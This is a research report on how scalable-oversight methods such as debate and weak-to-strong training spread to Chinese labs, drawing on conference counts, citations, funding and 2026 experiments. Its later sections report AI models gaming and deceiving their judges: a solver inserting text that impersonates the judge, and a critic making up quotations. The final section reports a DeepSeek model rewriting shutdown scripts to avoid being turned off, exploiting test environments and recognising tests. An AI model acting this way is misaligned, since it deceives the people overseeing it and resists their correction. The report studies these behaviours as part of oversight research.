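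AAAI's alignment track grew faster than the rest of the conference. The number of papers in the track rose by 61% from 2025 to 2026, while the material printed before them in the proceedings grew by about 37%. AAAI numbers those pages continuously, and the alignment papers begin on page 27,188 in 2025 and page 37,204 in 2026. Alignment's share of the conference was growing, but there is no sign that oversight made up a growing share of the alignment work.

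The AAAI schedule for Singapore lists 50 talks from the track, including only one of the three papers with matching titles, *FindTheFlaws*. *FindTheFlaws* was in a session called "Safety, Oversight, and Governance of Advanced AI Systems", alongside talks on reporting AI incidents, manipulative design in chatbots, detecting attempts to evade computing thresholds, and probes of a model's internal state.

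The paper numbers in the same schedule run as high as 752. If AAAI numbers submissions in order, the track received at least that many and accepted about one in seven. The count would then omit hundreds of rejected papers, whose authors also took up the subject, but AAAI does not publish the titles of those papers.

### Were the Chinese papers more than chance?

Three of the five matching papers came from Chinese institutions, including both 2025 papers. Well-known Western safety researchers used the track for other subjects. Stuart Russell co-wrote a paper on whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and Adam Gleave, of the safety research group FAR.AI, co-wrote three across the two years, all on attacks against AI systems. In the first year, the organizers came partly from the originating community, but the work on that community's best-known oversight methods came from Alibaba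 and Wuhan. This is evidence of real spread, because the originating community could not make Chinese researchers submit papers on debate to the track it helped open.

The evidence is thin, however. Whether three out of five is a high share depends on the share of AAAI papers that come from China, which the printed contents don't show because they list authors without their employers. If Chinese institutions produced half of the papers in the track, five papers drawn at random would include three or more from China half the time. If they produced a third, this would happen 21% of the time, and if they produced a fifth, about 6% of the time. Only in the last case would three out of five begin to suggest a special Chinese interest in oversight.

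Even these odds are too favorable, because they treat the five papers as independent. The same three people wrote both Alibaba papers, and Recchia and Chatrik Singh Mangat co-wrote the other two papers from 2026. The five papers therefore come from three teams, two of them Chinese. If Lang and colleagues had submitted their work elsewhere, Chinese institutions would have had one matching paper in two years.

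The track also leaves out most of the relevant Chinese work. None of the weak-to-strong papers from Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance described earlier is in it, nor is the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people judged critiques. AAAI's list is useful because it is complete and has clear limits, but it covers only one of many venues.

### From six papers a month to fifty-seven

Concordia AI has followed Chinese work more widely since 2023. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints relevant to frontier AI safety with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It sorted them into alignment, robustness, monitoring, and what it calls systemic safety, which includes watermarks and misuse in science. Later figures come from its July 2026 report, as given in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

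| Period | Chinese frontier AI safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | around 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Output grew more than ninefold in under three years. It grew fastest at the start, when the monthly figure doubled in about five months. Between June 2025 and April 2026, it grew at a rate that would double it in about fifteen months. The first two figures are averages and the last two are for single months, which can be unusually high or low because researchers often finish papers for the same conference deadlines. April 2026 does not seem to have been exceptional, though. The American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host visited China in July 2026, put the output in Concordia's database at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year in its notes to *Nathan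 Goes to China*.

The same notes give the starting point as "a couple of papers a month" in 2023, while Concordia's average for most of that year was six. The difference may come from the early months of 2023, which Concordia's average left out. The starting figure affects how large the growth appears, since a rise from two papers to 57 is about 28-fold.

Some of the growth may also come from the way Concordia selects papers. In 2024 it included only research on frontier models, which meant large general models and AI for science. It gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples and excluded GPT-3. As large open models became easier to obtain, researchers could do the same kind of study on a large model instead of a small one, and Concordia would begin to count it. The number of papers could therefore rise because of better access to models as well as more interest in safety.

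The rule is a particular problem for scalable oversight because weak-to-strong experiments deliberately use small models such as GPT-2. Read strictly, it would exclude these experiments even though they study how to supervise superhuman AI. Concordia noticed the same effect in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where it found few Chinese papers partly because much of the work used models too small to count.

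Concordia has no category for scalable oversight. Its largest research direction in 2024 was alignment, which also covers human values across languages, methods for removing knowledge from a model, and the behavior of groups of AI agents. Its averages imply about 130 papers for the first thirteen months. Of the fifteen slides on notable work, one covers oversight, together with research on the social side of alignment. Both examples on that slide come from Yang Yaodong.

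Two years later, the podcast's survey of Chinese safety research had a similar emphasis. It lists eight papers, on subjects such as AI systems that copy themselves, models that behave differently during tests, deception and attacks on robots. None is about debate or weak-to-strong training. The host chose papers that resembled well-known Western work, so the list is not a fair sample, but someone looking for common ground would probably have mentioned oversight if it had become prominent.

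If scalable oversight made up the same share of Concordia's papers as of the AAAI track, the 57 papers from April 2026 would include about two on oversight by the strict count and three by the generous one. This estimate is rough, and the real number could be quite different because the two collections follow different rules. Concordia's ninefold growth covers Chinese safety research as a whole and may include very little scalable oversight, so it is weak evidence that oversight research spread.

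### What makes a paper Chinese

Comparisons between countries are even less certain. The podcast's host guessed that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. Chinese output would match the low end of that range but would be less than a fifth of the English-speaking total if that total were 300. The host concluded that the two differ by multiples rather than by orders of magnitude, and the guess is too rough to support a much more precise conclusion.

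The answer also depends on how papers are assigned to countries. If they are assigned by lead author, the paper on competence and conformity by Kim, Yi and colleagues is Korean. If every country involved is credited, the paper counts once each for South Korea, China and the United States. Under Concordia's rule, someone has to judge whether the Chinese contribution was substantial.

To make Concordia's 2024 list of key research groups, a group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on three or more of the papers. The people who guided the work are usually listed there. Eleven groups qualified, including a ByteDance team and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of the groups because the researchers who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

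By July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, according to EconoTimes, and 20 of them were at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written roughly one in ten of the papers. Some of the 17 added groups may already have been working on safety. If Concordia still required three papers, more groups would have qualified simply because each was publishing more.

The importance of universities is a difference from how scalable oversight began, which was mostly at companies, with philanthropic money for the work around them. China has little philanthropic money for such work. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported on by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign nonprofits cannot easily fill the gap because they must either register an office in China or work through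 a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

University researchers usually need publications to advance, so a method that can produce a clear result within a few months appeals to them whatever they think about superhuman AI. This gives some support to the view that the methods spread more easily than concern about the safety problem. But researchers at American and European universities face the same pressure, and it does not prevent anyone from caring about the problem.

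Oversight may also fit this university pattern less well than other safety topics do. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaohongshu have contributed to the papers described so far, alone or with universities. Large companies have a use for a cheaper way to train strong models, and they have the computing power to try it.

Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an index of AI research for the first quarter of that year. According to the index, research in mainland China was more concentrated on popular topics than research anywhere else, while American work covered a broader range. It also shows that universities and public institutes formed the backbone of Chinese research, with a few leading companies and new laboratories having a concentrated influence. If Chinese researchers move quickly toward popular topics, a burst of papers is to be expected after a famous OpenAI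 result, and the burst alone is weak evidence that they shared OpenAI's worry.

### Why weak-to-strong training arrived so quickly

Chinese researchers took up the two best-known methods at very different speeds. Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. By the end of February 2024, groups at Huawei and Beijing Jiaotong University had built on it, and the Peking University survey covered it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, but the earliest Chinese test described here that used a weaker judge is the Beijing Jiaotong group's, nearly six years later, though there may be an earlier one.

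Publication dates can make these delays look longer than they were. Lang and colleagues presented their debate paper at the Philadelphia meeting in early 2025, and AAAI (2025) published the proceedings that April. But full papers were due on August 15, 2024, so the Alibaba group had a complete version about eight months after the OpenAI paper appeared.

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that weak-to-strong training was easy to copy, because its code was public and it needed no human participants. Alibaba's open Qwen family included models of several sizes, and researchers had a shared metric to improve, performance gap recovered (PGR). Testing debate on real questions required recruiting people or waiting for language models that could argue.

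The wait for capable language models accounts for much of the six years. Researchers in the West also had trouble testing debate before such models existed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one of the first encouraging results, appeared only in 2023 and still used human debaters. Chinese researchers' work came long after the 2018 proposal, but at most a year or so after the experiment became practical.

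Research with human judges offers a partial check on whether cost explains the delay. Bowman and colleagues ran their small trial in 2022, when suitable models were already available, and Wen and colleagues published their comparable experiment in 2025. The Chinese counterpart to a study that needed people thus took more than two years to appear, compared with about two months for one that needed only models. One pair of studies cannot rule out other causes. OpenAI was far better known by the end of 2023 than in 2018, and ChatGPT's success had drawn many more Chinese researchers into work on language models.

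The early papers are weak evidence of motive because the work was easy to copy. A group risked little by spending a few weeks adapting public code, whether it hoped to supervise superhuman AI or to publish by the next deadline. The Alibaba group returned to the subject for a second year, which took a longer commitment and is better evidence of lasting interest.

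## What citations, co-authorship and stated motives show

The full texts of papers can help show whether researchers in different countries read each other's work or have the same goals for their research, which paper counts cannot. Researchers cite the work they build on, give a reason for their research, and often name the people who funded or helped them. The comparison below covers six papers, chosen by hand, from five teams.

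Four of the papers are Chinese: the study by Sang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University, the two by Lang and colleagues at Alibaba, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which also has authors in Singapore. The other two come from people close to the AI safety community. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could tell when GPT-4 was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker language models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Neither paper has an author at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of these researchers work at small research organizations, and they are connected to the community through funding and personal contacts.

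| Paper | Authors' institutions | Reason given at the start | Measure of success | Funders and people thanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues, 2024 | Beijing Jiaotong University | People will be unable to judge superhuman models | Accuracy of the weak labels and of the student | None named |
| Lang and colleagues, 2025 | Alibaba | People will be unable to judge superhuman models | Accuracy and PGR | None named |
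| Lang and colleagues, 2026 | Alibaba | People will be unable to judge superhuman models | Accuracy and PGR | None named |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, 2026 | Three institutions in China, two in Singapore | More capable models without human feedback | Win rates on two chat benchmarks | Chinese and Singaporean public funds, Zhongguancun Academy, a fellowship in Singapore |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Modulo Research, two other small organizations, Princeton, Georgia Tech | Keeping increasingly capable AI aligned | People's accuracy and the probability they gave the right answer | Open Philanthropy; Samuel Bowman and others |
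| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Palaestra Research, one independent researcher | Better training on work that is hard to check | How well the judge sorts right answers from wrong ones | Coefficient Giving, Thinking Machines; Julian Michael and others |

### Money and personal contacts

The clearest difference is in funding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded both of the papers from outside China, and had earlier funded OpenAI and Bowman's university research. None of the four Chinese papers lists it or any other funder from the AI safety community. Only one lists any funding, which came from public and institutional sources in China and Singapore.

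The two teams outside China also knew people who had worked on the earlier experiments. Recchia and colleagues thank Bowman for giving them the data from his 2022 trial. In the forum post that announced their study, Elasky and colleagues thank Julian Michael, first author on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which Bowman co-wrote. The three Chinese papers without named funders thank nobody. Acknowledgements are weaker evidence than the funding, since researchers can get advice without mentioning it in print.

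Funding affects which experiments a group can run. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid people $17.50 per question, or $840 each for the full set, which comes to about $89,000 for 106 participants before bonuses. The Alibaba experiments each ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A team without a funder interested in oversight therefore has a practical reason to use a small model in place of a person, whatever its motive. Wen and colleagues' trial with 32 graduates shows that Chinese groups can run human experiments too, but it is the only Chinese study described so far that tests human judges of this kind.

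### Reasons for the work

The stated reasons do not divide neatly by country. Three of the four Chinese papers begin with the problem that people will be unable to supervise superhuman models. Elasky and colleagues, with money from a safety funder, begin with a problem in training today's models. Language models have improved quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as programming, but more slowly at tasks like creative writing and designing experiments. Human ratings of this work are expensive and slow to collect, and ratings from other models are unreliable. A company that only wanted better products could give the same reason.

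They discuss the safety problem later in the paper, so sorting papers by their first paragraph would put this one in the wrong group. They describe scalable oversight as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system, a definition that combines the 2016 and 2022 meanings of the term. They also connect their experiment to a proposed safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which debate training helps make a model honest.

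Researchers also borrow material from earlier papers' introductions. In their 2026 paper, Lang and colleagues reuse Burns and colleagues' example of a model that writes a million lines of code, but change the number to a billion. Both Alibaba papers cite the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but only for the claim that models will surpass human ability, and neither mentions extinction. A familiar example and a standard citation are not much evidence that the Alibaba researchers share the worry behind the statement, though they may well share it.

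*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* has the opposite emphasis, beginning with weak-to-strong training as a way to scale up what models can do. It mentions the supervision problem only in its review of earlier work, in a sentence about human feedback becoming insufficient once models surpass experts. That sentence cites the survey by Kim and colleagues and the co-alignment paper by Zeng and colleagues. The only early oversight papers it cites are the one on recursive reward modeling and the one by Burns and colleagues. The authors appear to have encountered the safety argument partly through later work from Asia, a route that a search for citations of the 2018 debate paper would miss.

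### What each team counted as success

The Chinese papers differ from the two papers from outside China more consistently in their measures than in their stated motives. The main result in both papers from outside China is whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In the Chinese papers, it is how well the strong model performs after training, although Sang and colleagues and the Alibaba group also report the weak supervisor's accuracy.

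Recchia and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a person could score 75% by accepting every answer. Oversight is useful only if people can do better than that. In their second study, participants read the model's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and then did research online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers.

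The people with this extra help scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten others who had no AI assistance also scored 73%. Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. In their first study, half of the 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked with the model. This improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

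Elasky and colleagues used a measure that penalizes blind trust directly. An F1 score combines two things: how often a verdict of a certain kind is correct, and how many of the cases that deserve that verdict the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts:

macro-F1 = (F1 for right answers + F1 for wrong answers) ÷ 2

If 75% of the answers are right and a judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 75%. The F1 score is about 0.86 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, because the judge never rejects an answer, so the macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

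Part of this difference comes from the data rather than the purpose. Sang and colleagues and the Alibaba group had less need for a special measure because they gave their models equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%, so ordinary accuracy would already reveal the problem.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* is further from oversight. In its main evaluation, a version of GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with its own on one benchmark and with those of an earlier GPT-4 on the other. The judge was therefore stronger than the model it evaluated, which is the reverse of the oversight problem. When the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5, and with human raters on a tenth of the material, the methods ranked in the same order. They also found that their method helped less when the gap between the weak and strong models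 was larger. The researchers treat this as guidance on which models to pair, but for an oversight researcher it would be a central result, since the gap between people and a superhuman model could be very large.

### What the citations reflect

The next table shows which of five founding works each paper cites in its introduction or its review of earlier research. The last column gives the number of posts from the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong that each paper cites in those sections.

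| Paper | Amodei 2016 | Irving 2018 | Christiano 2018 | Bowman 2022 | Burns 2023 | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Lang and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Lang and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
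| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The only paper that cites all five works is from Alibaba. A year later, the same three researchers cited two of the five. The number fell because only their first paper was about debate, not because they had lost contact with the field. A longer reference list also has more room for a founding paper, and the first Alibaba paper cites 54 works while Sang and colleagues cite 14. All four Chinese papers cite Burns and colleagues, but this is uninformative because they are all about weak-to-strong training.

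Some citations are mostly a matter of convention. Both Alibaba papers cite Amodei and colleagues (2016) for the point that good human supervision becomes harder to provide as models grow more capable than people, but that paper was about supervisors who lacked time, not ability. The sentence is almost identical in the two Alibaba papers, so the second citation probably came from the first paper rather than a fresh reading of the source. *The Oversight Game* makes a similar attribution, so the habit is not specific to Chinese papers. Neither of the two papers from outside China cites the 2016 paper, although it introduced the term they use.

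Other citations reflect real use. The Alibaba group built its experiments on OpenAI's published code and kept the default settings. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tested the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it lowered the average benchmark score from 35.2 to 25.3. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have done well by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest, a strategy that will help less as models come to know nearly everything people do. In a citation count, this reanalysis counts the same as the Alibaba group's passing reference to Amodei and colleagues.

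Sang and colleagues tested debate before a weaker judge, as Irving and colleagues had proposed, but for debate they cite only the paper by Du and colleagues, in which models cooperate. Their instructions mix the two ideas. The debaters defend opposite answers, but each is told to treat the other's explanation as additional information and update its own. The Alibaba group instead had the debaters attack each other's arguments. This difference, along with the difference between the judges, may partly explain why debate failed in Sang and colleagues' study and helped in the Alibaba group's.

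The gap in citations of forum posts is harder to interpret. Two ideas that oversight researchers often discuss, sandwiching and market-making, first appeared as forum posts, so anyone who covers them has to cite a forum. The Chinese papers cite only one forum post, the original proposal for market-making. Lang and colleagues tested market-making against debate, so they evidently read the forum when their subject required it. Six papers are too few to show whether Chinese researchers avoid the forums or just work on topics with less history there.

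Growth in a field also inflates citation counts. Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese safety papers a month in 2023 and 57 in April 2026. If one in twenty had always cited Irving and colleagues, citations would have risen from about four a year to a rate of about 34 a year with no change in researchers' interest in debate. A growing subfield also produces more of its own literature to cite. In the Alibaba papers, the passage on weak-to-strong research cites two works in 2025 and fourteen in 2026, including the group's own earlier paper. Citation counts are therefore more useful as a share of the papers on a topic, but interpreting them still requires reading how each paper uses the source.

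### Who cites the Chinese work

Recchia and colleagues cite neither Sang and colleagues nor the first Alibaba paper, by Lang and colleagues. Both were available, since Recchia and colleagues cite work from April 2025. The Alibaba paper was also easy to find, because it had been published that month in the AAAI alignment track, where Recchia's team later published. However, a study of human judges has less need to cite experiments in which every judge is a model.

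The missing citation to Wen and colleagues, who did test people, is more significant. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method did better than showing people the model's own answer and reasons. Wen and colleagues had made a similar comparison, and people did slightly better on mathematics questions after reading a Qwen model's critiques than after reading its answers. The difference was only about one question in 64, so it would not have overturned the statement, but it was among the closest evidence available.

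Elasky and colleagues had a stronger reason to cite the Chinese experiments. One difference they list between their 2026 study and earlier oversight research is that they test debate as a way to label answers for training, instead of mainly as a way to help a person or find the right answer. Sang and colleagues and the Alibaba group had already used debate to label answers for training in 2024 and 2025. In the 2026 study, unlike the Chinese experiments, the debaters choose their own positions and the answers are full solutions instead of short facts. But its introduction and background discuss neither Chinese paper, even though Elasky and colleagues try to explain results like the one in Beijing, where debate with a weak judge failed.

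A missing citation is poor evidence that Western researchers ignore Chinese work on oversight, because the Alibaba group also overlooked a Chinese paper, by Sang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong. Lang and colleagues at Alibaba describe their 2025 paper as the first to improve alignment by combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight in a simple way. The Beijing Jiaotong paper had appeared eleven months earlier with both terms in its title, and it used the same science questions and models from Alibaba's own Qwen family. Neither Alibaba paper cites it. Three teams worked on closely related ideas in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and none of the later ones built on the earlier work. The Beijing Jiaotong paper may simply have been little known.

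Elasky and colleagues do cite other kinds of Chinese work. They cite DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on training methods, and the multi-agent debate paper from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent to distinguish it from their own subject. Two of their five debater-judge pairs use only Qwen models. The Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's code and Anthropic's human preference dataset. The two communities therefore rely on each other's tools even where they do not discuss each other's findings on oversight.

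### Co-authors in other countries

Co-authorship is a stronger sign of contact than citation because co-authors have to work together. No institution appears on both sides of the six-paper sample. The eleven Chinese experiments described so far on weak-to-strong training, oversight debate and critiques allow a slightly larger count, which excludes papers on multi-agent debate and work led from South Korea.

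Three of the eleven papers have authors at institutions outside mainland China. Huawei worked with the University of Sydney, the paper on the contrastive method had co-authors at two universities in Singapore, and the study of reasoning by Yuan and colleagues had co-authors at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

For comparison, about 60% of papers were joint work between institutions and the rate of international cooperation was 29.9%, according to the headline of Caixin's report on AI research in early 2026. That rate may be a share of all papers or only of the joint ones, and if it covers only the joint ones, about 18% of all papers were international. Either way, the Chinese oversight experiments do not look unusually isolated, but there are only eleven papers, so one more or one fewer international project would change the international share by nine percentage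 points.

Only one of the eleven papers has an author at an American institution, and none has an author at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Direct collaboration is easier to find in surveys and position papers. The Peking University survey had co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, and the paper on competence and conformity had co-authors at Stanford and the University of Chicago. Researchers from different countries have therefore worked together to describe the problem, but most experiments on solving it have been done within one country.

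## Whether companies use these methods on their own models

In any country, a company's research group can publish work on oversight that the teams training its products ignore. Alibaba, ByteDance and Google DeepMind have all published research on debate or weak-to-strong training, but their product teams have a reason to adopt a method only if it improves on what they already use.

### How well debate worked in 2026

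Two studies from 2026 tested debate with capable models as a way to decide which answers to reward in training. In May, Elasky and colleagues measured whether debate produces more accurate labels. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a critic stated whether it agreed. The two then argued for two rounds before a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers mainly compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and nobody replies. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A computer could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

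The table shows the percentage-point gain in macro-F1, the measure that penalizes blind trust. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself instead of summarizing what the others had said.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
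| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | 14.0 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 / 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 / 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | 1.4 | 82 / 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 / 53 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

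In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had criticism to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at this task and a judge that checks the critic's claims. They suggest that developers check for both before relying on debate. But each of the five pairs met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. The three successful pairs also used the most capable models.

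Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further argument made no difference. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just extra computing power.

Google DeepMind used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August, whereas Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on their labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

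The DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The model wrote a solution, and a second copy with different instructions wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training then improved the model in both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

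Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

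The highest accuracy was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one, and 77.30% when the correct answers determined the reward. The paper reports this as a performance gap recovered of 45%:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

This figure is not comparable with the PGR in weak-to-strong papers, because its baseline is training without a critic rather than the weak supervisor's own score. The judge alone solved 66.70% of the problems. With that score as the baseline, as in the formula of Burns and colleagues, debate would recover about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%.

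Debate's advantage at the peak was only about two points. The team considers the lasting accuracy more important because developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so when to stop training, on tasks without known answers.

However, the critic learned to find fault rather than assist honestly, because it was rewarded for defeating correct solutions even though its instructions told it to confirm them. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time because the judge favored long critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations and easily persuaded the judge. This is evidence against Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is weak and there is no chance to reply. The team thinks debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. It also reports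 that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised the solver's accuracy but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training still raised accuracy to about the same peak as before. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, since a model that has learned to mislead may be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

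These results do not yet give a product team much reason to switch. Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because half of each training batch went to the critic and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Companies also need debate least in mathematics, because an automatic answer checker did better there. Debate would be more useful for judging open-ended research or summaries of long documents, but neither study tested it on such work.

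### Debate and AI critique at the leading labs

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds "no documented case" of frontier AI labs using scalable oversight protocols in production. This covers only the public record, and a lab could be using debate without announcing it. Even DeepMind's research paper describes its training algorithm and math problems as proprietary.

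The labs' best-known safety announcements from November 2026 do not contradict the finding, at least as Liu (刘, 2026) describes them in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk management policy; open release of its strongest models will face stricter review"). OpenAI explained how it manages risk from training to deployment and disclosed that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. Both decisions concern when to train a model rather than who judges its answers, which is what debate and weak-to-strong training address.

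Companies do use AI critique. According to Elasky and colleagues, training for work that is hard to check relies heavily on ratings by human experts, language models or both. They cite the technical reports on two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The rater may be as capable as the model it rates, in which case the method saves human labor but does not test whether a weaker supervisor can stay in control.

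Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to the *Comprehension Audits* paper. The paper also cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny describes a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews are among the main safeguards and people step in only for exceptions, and he places Anthropic at that stage. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that the staff had no choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. A second copy may catch careless errors, but the self-critique tests by Wen and colleagues suggest that it will often miss mistakes that both copies make.

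AI review can be hard to distinguish from debate. If a critic's first statement provides nearly all of the benefit, as Elasky and colleagues found, a company that shows its judge one independent critique is using a short form of debate. But they tested labeling answers, and their result may not hold in training. In DeepMind's early trials, a fixed critic that did not learn along with the solver worked no better than no critic. A company's use of an ordinary AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that it has adopted debate.

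### Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance

Alibaba has given the fullest account of these three. In April 2025, the company and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a chapter on the safety and governance of language models. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summarized it. Alibaba trains its models on examples of good answers and on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, with data tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. Annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and the company logs their work. Before release, Alibaba attacks its own models with two in-house tools, one of which automatically generates attacks in several languages and over several turns of conversation.

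Alibaba uses Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes answers according to written principles. Alibaba's principles concern safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance. The newsletter lists the method among the safeguards that work while the model is answering users, along with filters and a library of approved answers to common questions. Alibaba may therefore use it more to screen answers than to shape training.

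The summary mentions neither debate nor weak-to-strong training, although Alibaba's researchers had presented a paper combining the two weeks earlier. This fits the suspicion that research and product work are separate but does not prove it, since a report for general readers may leave out experimental methods. Concordia concluded that many of Alibaba's techniques resemble Western ones, that they are mainly meant to comply with Chinese rules, and that the report does not discuss catastrophic risks.

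DeepSeek has recently disclosed more about how it assesses risk. In October 2026, the headline of an issue of *AI Safety in China* referred to "how DeepSeek mitigates agentic reward hacking", where "agentic" describes models that carry out tasks on their own. The headline does not identify DeepSeek's method. DeepMind used debate against reward hacking, but developers have simpler options for agents, such as fixing the flawed tests that let an agent cheat, so DeepSeek's interest in the problem does not show that it uses debate.

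Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives some idea of how DeepSeek's model behaves. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change them. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

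Concordia found that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia considered this worth watching, although few of the tests contained such shortcuts. To avoid being turned off, the model also rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them.

The shutdown figures may be unreliable because the model often recognized well-known tests as tests, including the one for resisting shutdown, and it might behave better or worse when it does not suspect one. Concordia also worked only through the public interface, sending questions and reading the answers, so it could observe how the model behaved but could not tell whether debate, weak-to-strong training or AI critique helped produce that behavior.

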